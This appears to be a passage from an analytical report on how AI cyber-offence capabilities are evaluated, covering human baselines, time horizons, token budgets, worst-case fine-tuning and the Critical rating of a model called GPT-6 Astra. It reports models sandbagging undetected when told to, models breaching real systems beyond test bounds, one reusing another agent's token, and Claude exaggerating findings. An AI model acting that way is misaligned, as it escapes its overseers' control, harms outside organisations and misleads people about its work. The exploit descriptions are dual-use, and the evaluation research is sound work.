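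Agents did well against less experienced people in a later contest at an American university. The contest, described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, used 17 new challenges, so memorised solutions were unlikely to help. The researchers ran 12 combinations of agent software and Claude models alongside the human teams. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32.

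That second-place result is the best of 12 attempts, while each human team had one. The hacking contest also had few experts. Of the 41 competitors who took part in the study, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered a CTF before. They had an AI assistant, so their results are not a baseline for people working without AI.

### First-solve times

Some researchers use old contest results instead of recruiting people. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collected 40 tasks from four CTF competitions and recorded each task's first-solve time, which is how long the first successful human team took. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024, the best models working without hints solved tasks with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes.

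A first-solve time of 11 minutes doesn't show that those models could do 11 minutes of an expert's work, because it is the time of the fastest team that tried the challenge. That time tends to fall as more teams enter. For example, a challenge might take a typical team two hours, with about two thirds of teams needing between 44 minutes and 5.4 hours. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, the fastest of 100 teams would typically finish in about 10 minutes, and the fastest of 1,000 in about 5, even though the challenge would be just as hard.

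The winners may also have split up the work, so 11 minutes on the clock could mean half an hour of labour. A first-solve time can also be too long, because a team might leave a challenge until it has solved others or slept. Researchers can still use these times to rank tasks by difficulty, and Zhang and colleagues found that they predicted well which tasks the models of 2024 would fail. But *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) later found that some models did better on Cybench's hard tasks than on its medium ones.

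First-solve times can also affect other estimates. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used them as the main reference point to estimate how long other CTF tasks would take people. Peters later agreed that this could help explain why the paper's figures for AI ability were so much lower than METR's for software engineering.

### From task times to a time horizon

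A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete with a given chance of success. AISI uses an 80% chance for its cyber horizons. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Assign each task the time a human expert would need.
2. Run the model on each task several times and record how often it succeeds.
3. Fit a curve that shows how the success rate changes as tasks get longer.
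4. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

A common choice of curve is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the length of task the model completes half the time, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × 0.25^(1/b). If h is four hours and b is 1, the 80% horizon is one hour. If b is 2, it is two hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have different 80% horizons.

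AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled those in AISI's test suite and the model had 2.5 million tokens per task. The model itself might take much more or less than 16 minutes.

Researchers then plot the horizons of successive leading models against time to find how long the horizon takes to double. In November 2025, AISI estimated that it was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year. When any single model was left out, that estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

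AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for them. Most of the evidence about the strongest models comes from this end of the scale, where there is the least human data. Digital Today reported AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task that might take an expert about 12 hours. That would make the model about 70 times faster, but the 12-hour figure is rough.

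The 20 hours for The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate attack, is also an estimate by AISI's own description, and AISI does not explain how it arrived at the number. The estimate does not affect the doubling times, because AISI leaves its cyber ranges out of the horizon calculation.

### What happens if the human times are wrong

If AISI had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, correcting the error would halve each horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The numbers below are invented except for the 4.7 months.

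| Time since the first model | Horizon with the original human times | Horizon with every human time halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 9.4 months | 4 hours | 2 hours |

The horizons in both columns double every 4.7 months, so the correction only delays when models reach a given horizon, by one doubling time. They would reach a four-hour horizon after 14.1 months instead of 9.4.

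An error that affects only the long tasks is more serious. Suppose the short tasks' times are right, but the long tasks take half as long as the experts thought. The first model's horizon is still one hour, but the last model's is two hours instead of four. The horizon has then doubled once in 9.4 months instead of twice, and progress has been half as fast as it seemed. If the experts underestimated the long tasks, progress has been faster than it seemed. AISI is most exposed to this kind of error because its longest tasks have the fewest timings.

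The measured horizon can depend greatly on the choice of humans and tasks. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, reported that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, based on human times that relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates. Petrov and Volkov estimated a horizon of about an hour for agents in March 2025, using Hack The Box's records of a median participant's time. Their estimate also changed with how far down the leaderboard they looked for "experts", though it stayed within the same order of magnitude. Hack The Box times people from when they open a challenge to when they submit the flag, so anyone who never solves it has no recorded time. On hard challenges, this can make the typical participant look faster than they are.

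Peters later formed Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, which brought in ten security professionals for a larger study of 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at about three hours and found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Peters's first study had found a doubling time of about 5 months.

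Estimates of mid-2025 time horizons differ tenfold, but the recent doubling times from Peters, Lyptus and AISI are all between about 4.7 and 5.7 months, so the doubling time is better evidence than the horizon itself. It helps developers predict when they will need stronger safeguards, but a rating depends on what a model can do now. OpenAI's thresholds do not mention how long tasks take humans, so even an exact horizon would not show whether a model is High or Critical.

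### Experts as judges

Some parts of a threshold require judgement, such as whether an attack strategy is novel or a target is hardened. OpenAI relied partly on its own specialists' findings to rate Astra. A company can affect the result through its choice of experts, even if every expert is honest. For example, experts who have long worked with a developer may share its assumptions about what matters.

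Experts also need to see the complete record of runs, including the failures. They can't tell from a working exploit alone whether the model succeeded on its first attempt or its two-hundredth, or whether an engineer pointed it to the right file.

Even experts who look at the same flaw may disagree on its severity. In the university study, testers gave each of their findings a severity level, and the researchers later assigned a final one. An appendix lists both ratings for 64 of the testers' valid findings. The ratings match for 40 of these, or about 63%, compared with about 24% expected from random ratings with the same mix of levels. The researchers put 25 of the findings at the highest level, 11 more than the testers did.

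Six testers reported default passwords on the same type of server-management device. One rated the flaw at the highest severity level, and the other five rated it one level lower. The researchers gave all six findings the highest level. They had consulted the university and may have known better what an intruder could do with the device, but a study that used the testers' own ratings would have awarded different points for the same work.

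Judgements about harm and policy are harder still. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed experts on AI-enabled worms, programs that spread from one computer to another by themselves. The experts' median estimate of the chance that an attack would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that the ability to make such worms was widely available. But they disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would help most, and GovAI cautioned that the sample was small.

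A developer can make expert judgement more reliable by having several people assess the same evidence separately and publishing how often they agreed. The Delphi method is a long-established way of doing this, in which experts give their estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone else's, and then revise their own. This can correct a careless estimate, but if the developer left failed runs out of the evidence, the experts may agree on the wrong answer.

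### What a fair comparison needs

People and models should have equal tools, but giving them the same computer does not always ensure this. In the university study, a graphical interface helped the people in one case and the command line helped ARTEMIS in another. Testers must also decide whether the people may use AI. If the question is whether the model can replace a professional today, the people should have the tools that professionals now use, including any AI tools.

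A comparison with human experts can count elapsed hours or hours of labour. ARTEMIS averaged almost three sub-agents at once and sometimes had eight, so its ten hours may have included nearly 30 hours of sub-agent work. Labour is the better measure for comparing skill, though elapsed time matters more to an attacker in a hurry. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test. Most last one to two weeks, so a person who learns the network slowly and exploits it later would do worse in the study than in ordinary work.

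Pay affects how hard people try. The university paid each tester a fixed fee, so finding a tenth flaw earned them nothing extra. A bonus for each valid finding would have better matched the incentives of a criminal or a bug hunter. Many contest entrants have even less reason to persist. Evaluators should also report how much work went into preparing an agent, because 500 hours of engineering could give it an advantage over its human opponents.

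It is difficult to ensure that competitors on a real network have equal information. Tester P1, who won, had done considerable research on the university's public systems before getting a virtual machine. ARTEMIS may also have benefited from a competitor's experience. The researchers designed a second version of its software after studying how tester P2 had approached the same network, but they do not specify whether the scored runs used that version.

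Human and AI participants should both know how the testers will score their work. The university study told the professionals to give a client the best value, but awarded extra points for technically difficult exploits. ARTEMIS's instructions were to "find, exploit, and log all vulnerabilities", which matched the scoring better. P4 confirmed many flaws without exploiting them, which might have been a sensible choice for a client but a poor one for the leaderboard.

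Judges should also not know which reports came from a machine. Lin and colleagues built ARTEMIS themselves, and they describe no attempt to hide which reports it wrote. Hiding this would have taken some editing, because several of ARTEMIS's report titles began with the word "Critical".

If a threshold describes work that would normally take a team, the model should be compared with a team. The ten testers together found 49 different flaws, while the better version of ARTEMIS found nine. They also spent about ten times as long, so a fairer test would compare them with ten runs of ARTEMIS. Those runs might still do much worse than the ten people if they kept finding the same flaws. Most of the testers found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people.

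AI 2027's *Security Forecast* defines an AI's "hacking horizon" as the time a top five-person team would need for tasks the AI can complete with a 50% success rate at equal cost. This is a harder standard than the time one person would need. A five-person team might finish a 20-hour individual task in as little as four hours if its members could divide the work perfectly, or take nearly 20 if each step depended on the last.

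Few developers could afford to time such teams on realistic attacks. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* estimates that a complete offensive operation can take an expert weeks or months. At $60 an hour, five professionals working full-time for four weeks would cost $48,000 for one attempt at one operation. A second attempt would need a new team, because the first would already know how to get in.

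## Whether tests miss what models can do

A model that breaks into a target unaided has shown that it can, but a failure is harder to interpret because the test itself may have limited the model's performance.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack. If a capable model would pass the test 90% of the time and an incapable one never would, a failure lowers that chance to about 9%. If poor tools mean that a capable model would pass only 40% of the time, the same failure lowers it only to about 38%. These numbers are invented, but testers can roughly estimate the real ones by changing one test condition at a time and seeing how much the score changes.

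### Computing budget

The best measurements concern how many tokens a model may use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Each doubling of the tokens adds about 5.4 percentage points. If a developer set its danger level at 20% and stopped testing at 10 million tokens, it would measure 17.5% and conclude that the model fell short. With about 14 million tokens, the same model would reach 20%.

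Tight token limits matter most on long tasks, which use more tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. That is equivalent to about 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time AISI had measured with the smaller budget. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's suite takes about 12 hours. But no model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate attack, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so a test with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no completions.

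AISI also found that the horizon grew faster at the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year. A developer that keeps its budget fixed to compare models may therefore underestimate how quickly they are approaching a threshold.

Testers can check whether they stopped too early by looking at how the score changes near the end of the token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's researchers counted further growth as weak if, at the current rate, a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. All ten models they ran on 71 CTF tasks were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score within 100 million tokens. That is much better evidence that the model could not do better than a failure at 2.5 million tokens would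 be, although better tools might still have helped.

Developers can afford larger budgets for many of these tests. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. AISI and Irregular suggest finding the budget at which each success costs the least. That is a sensible way to estimate what a criminal would spend, but the resulting budget may be too low when testing for a Critical rating, because a government attacking a power grid could pay far more.

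### Attempts, tools and refusals

The number of attempts can change a score as much as the budget does. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten long attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 27% of its attempts but solved six of the tasks at least once. According to OpenAI, Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts and solved nine tasks at least once.

A model can also do better if it may submit several answers within one run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found average gains of 6 to 17 percentage points on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On one set of difficult exam questions, the gain was 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. Hackers often get this feedback automatically, because they can see whether an exploit worked. A test that allows only one answer could therefore underestimate what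 a model could do with a private copy of its target.

The tools around a model can matter just as much. RAND's retest changed the model and the tool together, but the university study of professional testers ran GPT-5 in both ARTEMIS and CyAgent, and it did much better in ARTEMIS. Access to the target also matters. CyberScoop reported that the security company XBOW found Mythos Preview did much worse without access to the live website it was examining. A limit on the number of rounds can also affect a comparison. When OpenAI raised the ExploitBench limit from 300 rounds to 600, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and another OpenAI model narrowed.

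Refusals used to have little effect on cyber scores. OpenAI's o3, for example, refused only 0.7% of the time in the company's 2025 cyber tests. Newer models refuse more often. On a biology test, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. The 90% is an upper limit, because Astra would probably have got some of those questions wrong. Testing a version that does not refuse measures a model's ability better than adjusting its score this way.

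Developers also use classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests or responses. With its filters on, Astra refused every exploit task that Infobae described, so its score on them does not measure its underlying ability.

A model might also fail on purpose, and OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could often do so undetected.

### The version tested

Developers often give testers an unfinished model and then keep training it. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. The newer version that AISI received also did better than the first on both of AISI's cyber ranges.

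AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A developer that relies on an old version's results could therefore overestimate or underestimate what the new version can do, so it has to repeat the important tests on the version it plans to release.

### OpenAI's search for a worst case

The most thorough published attempt to find the upper limit of what a model can do was made on gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back or add new safeguards. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, and they reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

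The researchers imagined a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and trained it on 264 CTF challenges, using the same reinforcement learning methods that OpenAI uses for its own products. The model had a terminal with hacking tools and a web browser, and the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

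The training raised scores on the professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss stayed below o3. On five cyber ranges, all the models scored zero unless they received hints. The researchers also tried training gpt-oss on another model's successful runs and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

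Removing refusals could not help because the original model already accepted every cyber task. Browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its mistakes were general, such as giving up too early, misusing tools or wasting time on slow commands, and a few hundred more hacking puzzles would not necessarily correct them.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but that the number would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network. They concluded that gpt-oss and every other model OpenAI had evaluated were below High in cybersecurity.

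This study suggests that removing gpt-oss's refusals and training it on CTF challenges would probably not have been enough alone to turn it into a High model. The scores of zero on the ranges are also useful evidence, because four of the five ranges were easy and the researchers expected a professional to solve them all. A model that cannot complete an easy simulated attack is unlikely to automate a harder real one with the same tools.

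The researchers acknowledged that using a simple agent and having no examples of real zero-days to train on could have kept the scores down. Attackers can keep working on downloaded weights for years, using methods that did not exist in 2025.

The comparison with o3 supports a rating below High only if o3's rating was right, and o3 did not get the extra training. AISI later found that o3 was still improving on CTF tasks at 50 million tokens, so its scores at smaller budgets may have understated its ability. OpenAI's researchers expected most differences in the set-up to favour gpt-oss, so o3 was probably the stronger model, but that does not show how far either model is from the threshold.

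### What XBOW got from GPT-5

OpenAI also rated GPT-5 below High when it released the model in August 2025. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 did about as well as o3 on CTF challenges and could not complete any cyber range without help. Later that month, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported much better results in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. Their company, XBOW, sells automated penetration tests in which a central coordinator directs specialised AI agents.

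XBOW's previous system used a mix of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. When XBOW switched to GPT-5, the success rate on its own benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. In a single run, the GPT-5 system found 70% of the flaws that the old system had found, while the old system found only 23% of those that the GPT-5 system had found. XBOW also tried both systems on real targets from HackerOne, a platform where companies invite hackers to look for flaws, and the GPT-5 system broke into nearly twice as many in the same amount of time.

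Both systems used XBOW's software, so these figures show that GPT-5 was better than the models it replaced, but not how much the software added to GPT-5. To measure that, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 on the same targets with simpler tools. The university study made such a comparison, and its result makes XBOW's explanation more plausible.

XBOW also has a commercial reason to argue that a model needs a good platform, because it sells one. It depends on developers too. It was in a select group with early access to GPT-5.5 and praised the model for a "step change" in finding vulnerabilities (XBOW, 2026).

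De Moor and Ziegler did not dispute OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5, in which OpenAI had warned that better tools could raise the scores substantially. The system's success on real websites is relevant to one part of OpenAI's definition of High, the automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. But older models could already do some of this work in XBOW's software, so GPT-5 may not have removed a bottleneck. OpenAI's tests probably missed some of GPT-5's ability, but XBOW's results are not enough to show that the rating was wrong.

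### Incidents outside the tests

Even a well-funded test may not show what happens on a real, defended network. Since 2025, several incidents have provided some evidence.

| Incident | Model and rating at the time | Relevant part of OpenAI's thresholds | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, High; an unreleased prototype with no announced rating | Critical: a novel attack from start to finish, given only a goal | A live company that detected and stopped the attack |
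| AISI's test, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, High | None met; shows attempts to plan and build an attack | No known break-in to an outside system by Sol |
| Irregular's test, disclosed August 2026 | An unnamed OpenAI model | Exploiting a flaw, a small part of High | A real website with a basic flaw |
| Three cases in Anthropic's review, 2026 | Claude models, not on OpenAI's scale | Parts of a real attack, as in High | At least two organisations had not noticed |
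| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude, not on OpenAI's scale | High: removing bottlenecks to scaling | About 30 organisations with unknown defences |

The Hugging Face breach is the strongest evidence of what models can do. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models used stolen credentials and zero-days to run code on Hugging Face's servers and take test answers from its live database. Axios's *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes how the models gained higher privileges and moved through the company's internal systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Epoch AI counted at least three zero-days across the two companies' systems.

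The models had to work out for themselves how to reach a goal, which is part of the second route to Critical. OpenAI also noted that advanced models could find new ways into real systems without the source code, which many exploit benchmarks provide. It concluded that the abilities measured in AISI's ranges "do apply in real-world settings". The models used a substantial amount of computing power just to reach the internet, so a test that allowed much less might have recorded a failure.

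But OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models, so the attack does not show what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done alone. Hugging Face's defences detected the intrusion but did not stop it from reaching the database. That is consistent with a "reasonably hardened" target, though the public accounts do not establish whether Hugging Face also met the stricter standard for Critical. One successful campaign also does not show how often the models would succeed.

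The incident at AISI is much weaker evidence. OpenAI (2026) reported that two of 19 unauthorised events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and models from another developer caused the rest. AISI had turned off Sol's classifiers and asked it to attack simulated networks. Sol reused another agent's access token for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and registered accounts with outside services. It also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, but the set-up did not work. This shows initiative and some ability to plan, but not that Sol could break into a well-defended target.

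In Irregular's test, an OpenAI model attacked a real website that it treated as part of the exercise. It exploited a basic flaw, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI said the attack involved no zero-day. Many existing attack programs can exploit basic flaws, so this incident would be consistent with a rating well below Critical, or even below High.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber test runs and found three cases of models reaching real systems, according to SC Media. In one, a model published a malicious package in a public software library, and real machines downloaded and ran it. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identified the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model.

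Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. This doesn't measure how often the models succeed when they attack real companies, because most runs probably gave them no opportunity to attack one. The incidents are also less independent than they look. SC Media reports that Irregular traced the incidents its customers publicly disclosed to the same problem in one test scenario.

The espionage campaign is the only one of these incidents in which people deliberately used a model to attack real organisations. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made the main decisions. Claude also sometimes invented credentials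 or exaggerated what it had found.

People were still directing the attacks, so the campaign does not meet the part of the Critical definition that rules out human intervention. It is more relevant to High, since the attackers seem to have needed much less human labour. At about the time RAND began its trial of less skilled people with chatbots, a skilled group was already using an agent to attack real companies. A developer that relied only on the trial would have missed this danger.

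### What a lack of incidents can show

If models are so capable, safeguards may be one reason criminals have not caused more damage with them. In July, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their models' strongest cyber abilities, and that models with downloadable weights had not caught up. It cited an estimate by AISI and Irregular that one such model, GLM 5.2, was between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in capability. Anthropic had released those two models four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI thought the restricted models had probably mostly helped defenders so far, and pointed to a large increase in the number of serious flaws that people were disclosing and fixing.

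Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed. At least two of the organisations in Anthropic's review learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them. Anthropic had detailed records of its models' actions, but a criminal would not share such records with the victim. An investigator might find a stolen password or a malicious program without being able to tell that an AI model had used it. The number of reported incidents can also rise because companies look harder for them, as Anthropic did when it searched its old test runs.

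Luck also affects what a test reveals. Irregular's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. If Irregular had chosen another name, the model might not have attacked anyone, even though it would have been just as capable.

A lack of attacks would be more informative if many people had a capable model without safeguards. If someone releases the weights of a model as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol, criminals will be able to remove its refusals and run it without a developer monitoring them. If serious attacks then remain rare for a year or two, despite investigators looking for them, the claim that ratings exaggerate the danger would be much stronger.

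## The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra, clause by clause

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is rated Critical for cyber risk if it meets either of two conditions. Each condition contains several requirements, all of which must hold, so anyone checking Astra's rating has to look for evidence of each requirement separately.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion on the night of 6 August 2026, from internal tests and some expert assessments, and announced it the next day. It called the evidence preliminary and said it would test the model further with government agencies and AI safety organisations. On 10 August, Axios reported that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities during safety testing" (*OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026), which was a stronger claim than OpenAI had made.

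OpenAI made that claim on 1 September. As evidence, it cited Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, Astra's results on a private version of that test built from 20 newer flaws, and two attacks that OpenAI's specialists had supervised, one on a browser and one on an operating system. It did not explain how much weight it gave each result or which of the two conditions Astra had met. In its system card of 3 September, OpenAI gave more detail and quoted both conditions, but again did not say which one Astra had met.

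OpenAI's summaries suggest that it had the first condition in mind. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra can find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems". This omits the requirements that the systems be critical and that the exploits cover all severity levels. A model that could exploit only minor flaws in well-protected but unimportant programs would fit the summary without meeting the formal condition.

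OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical because, in its tests, Sol could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not complete an attack on a hardened target by itself. The supervised attacks on the browser and the operating system tested whether Astra could do more, so they are the most important evidence for its higher rating.

### The browser and the kernel

In most AI-assisted vulnerability research, a person chooses which part of a program to examine, suggests ideas and stops the model from following dead ends. OpenAI barred its specialists from doing any of this. They could only supervise Astra for safety and check its results.

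Astra received a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the program and common research tools, including debuggers and disassemblers (which turn a compiled program back into readable instructions). It also had web access and could run up to 64 subagents in parallel.

In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and, after 29 hours, had a working attack that escaped the sandbox. The specialists then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public product. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. If a victim opened a prepared HTML file, the attacker could run commands on the victim's computer.

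The other target was an operating-system kernel in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws and developed an exploit that gave an ordinary user root access, meaning full control of the machine. This is called local privilege escalation, and it helps only an attacker who can already run programs on the computer. A browser exploit could provide that ability, but OpenAI does not report that Astra combined the two attacks.

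Astra did more work than the elapsed hours suggest. If all 64 subagents had run throughout the 41-hour browser test, they would have worked a total of 2,624 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year. The actual total was probably lower, since 64 was the maximum.

OpenAI's two accounts of these tests differ. In its earlier announcement, on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra had chained multiple operating-system flaws, but according to the system card, Astra used one flaw to complete the exploit. The announcement also didn't mention that browser protections were missing. Astra still succeeded against the official browser and gained root access, but the announcement made both results look somewhat more impressive than they were.

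A more serious gap is that OpenAI does not say how many attempts were made or how many failed. It describes "several" evaluations on targets "including" the browser and the kernel, so its specialists may have tried other targets too. It also reports no attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol on the same two targets with the same tools and time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the success came from the better model rather than a generous set-up.

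OpenAI withheld the product names and technical details because the flaws might still be unfixed. That is a good reason, but it means the public has to take the company's word for both results.

### Sandbox Bench

OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench provides broader evidence of Astra's ability to find unknown flaws. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 targets, while Sol succeeded on one. At least nine of Astra's successes involved previously unreported flaws.

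Astra broke four of the five runtimes (software that runs other programs), five of the 14 file parsers (code that reads files) and one of the three egress proxies (gateways that control what leaves a network). Sol's only success was on a runtime. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

These results are weaker evidence about hardened targets. OpenAI explains that its security does not depend on the runtimes alone, because containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines surround them. An intruder who compromised a runtime would still have to escape from these other layers.

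### Irregular's results

Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The testers give the model an objective they can verify, such as reading protected data, but they don't plant any flaws or prepare a route to the objective. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%).

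The 86 successes do not amount to 86 zero-days, because a model could solve some challenges by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic configuration. Irregular reports "multiple" new zero-days without a total, and describes three:

- In a widely used open-source database, Astra found a flaw and built an exploit that ran code on the server. An attacker would need network access to the server. The flaw was present in several release lines, including the latest.
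- In a common browser's JavaScript engine, Astra achieved code execution, but the testers had disabled the browser's content sandbox. A real attacker would also need a way out of the sandbox.
- On an up-to-date mobile device, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them.

Astra solved nine of the ten long scenarios in CyScenarioBench and Sol solved six, so Astra solved at least three that Sol had not. Other OpenAI models had already solved all but one of these. Astra's average success rate of 59%, against Sol's 27%, is therefore better evidence of progress than the number of scenarios it solved.

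Astra hardly improved on Sol at evasion, which means avoiding security software and detection. On Irregular's short evasion tasks, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%. Astra succeeded every time on the short tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An attacker who can break in but is often detected is less dangerous to a company with a good security team.

### The difficulty levels and the seven Elite challenges

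Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by how hard it predicted they would be.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Success rates did not fall steadily as predicted difficulty rose. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra scored nine points higher on Hard than on Medium, though that difference could be chance. Even if the 219 challenges below Elite were all Medium or Hard, in equal numbers, the margin of error on the difference would be more than 12 points. Still, the labels are a poor guide to which challenges are difficult for these models, so the "Elite" label alone does not establish that a challenge is beyond them.

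Seven challenges are also too few to show that Astra cannot solve challenges of this kind. If its true success rate is p, and the seven are a random sample of such challenges, the chance that it fails all of them is (1 − p)⁷. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

Astra could therefore succeed on about 35% of similar targets and still have scored zero. The seven targets may also not be a random sample. If they have the same defences, a model that fails on one will probably fail on the others, so the seven failures would be weaker evidence than seven independent ones.

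But Astra's failure on all seven Elite challenges does provide some information about it. If Elite challenges were no harder for Astra than Hard ones, on which it succeeded 39% of the time, it would fail all seven only about 3% of the time, so they probably are harder. Sol succeeded on Hard challenges 17% of the time, and the same calculation gives a 27% chance of failing all seven, so its zero is very weak evidence.

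### Whether Irregular's results contradict OpenAI's

Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI's specialists reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened kernel. These findings conflict only if the targets were equally well protected and Astra had a similar opportunity to attack them.

The most likely difference is in the meaning of "hardened". OpenAI used the word for the official release of a browser, with the protections that ordinary users get. Irregular does not define "fully hardened", which could mean those same protections or a stricter configuration set up by a careful security team. In Irregular's published browser example, which used a weaker configuration than OpenAI's final test, Astra ran code inside the browser's process. This supports the claim that Astra can do the first part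 of a browser attack, but only OpenAI has reported a test in which Astra also did the second part, escaping the sandbox.

Astra may also have had fewer resources in Irregular's tests, which OpenAI says ran without public internet access. Irregular published no time or token limit for FrontierCyber. If Irregular gave Astra only a few hours on each challenge, Astra might have failed on targets it could have broken in 41 hours with 64 subagents.

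Irregular gave a success rate for a fixed set of challenges, while OpenAI described two successes out of an unknown number of attempts. A model that broke one hardened target in ten could produce both results.

Irregular might settle the question by running Astra on the same browser release with OpenAI's tools and time limit, which would test Astra's ability. OpenAI could instead let Irregular run the finished exploit on a machine that Irregular had set up, but that would show only whether the exploit works.

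### The first condition

The first condition requires a model to build working exploits of "all severity levels" for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human help.

**"Many" and "hardened".** OpenAI has described only two hardened targets that Astra broke. It chose which targets to describe and may have left out failures, so nobody can safely generalise from these two. If they had been a random sample of hardened systems, two successes out of two would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 22%. Even that rate would cover what most people would call "many" systems worldwide.

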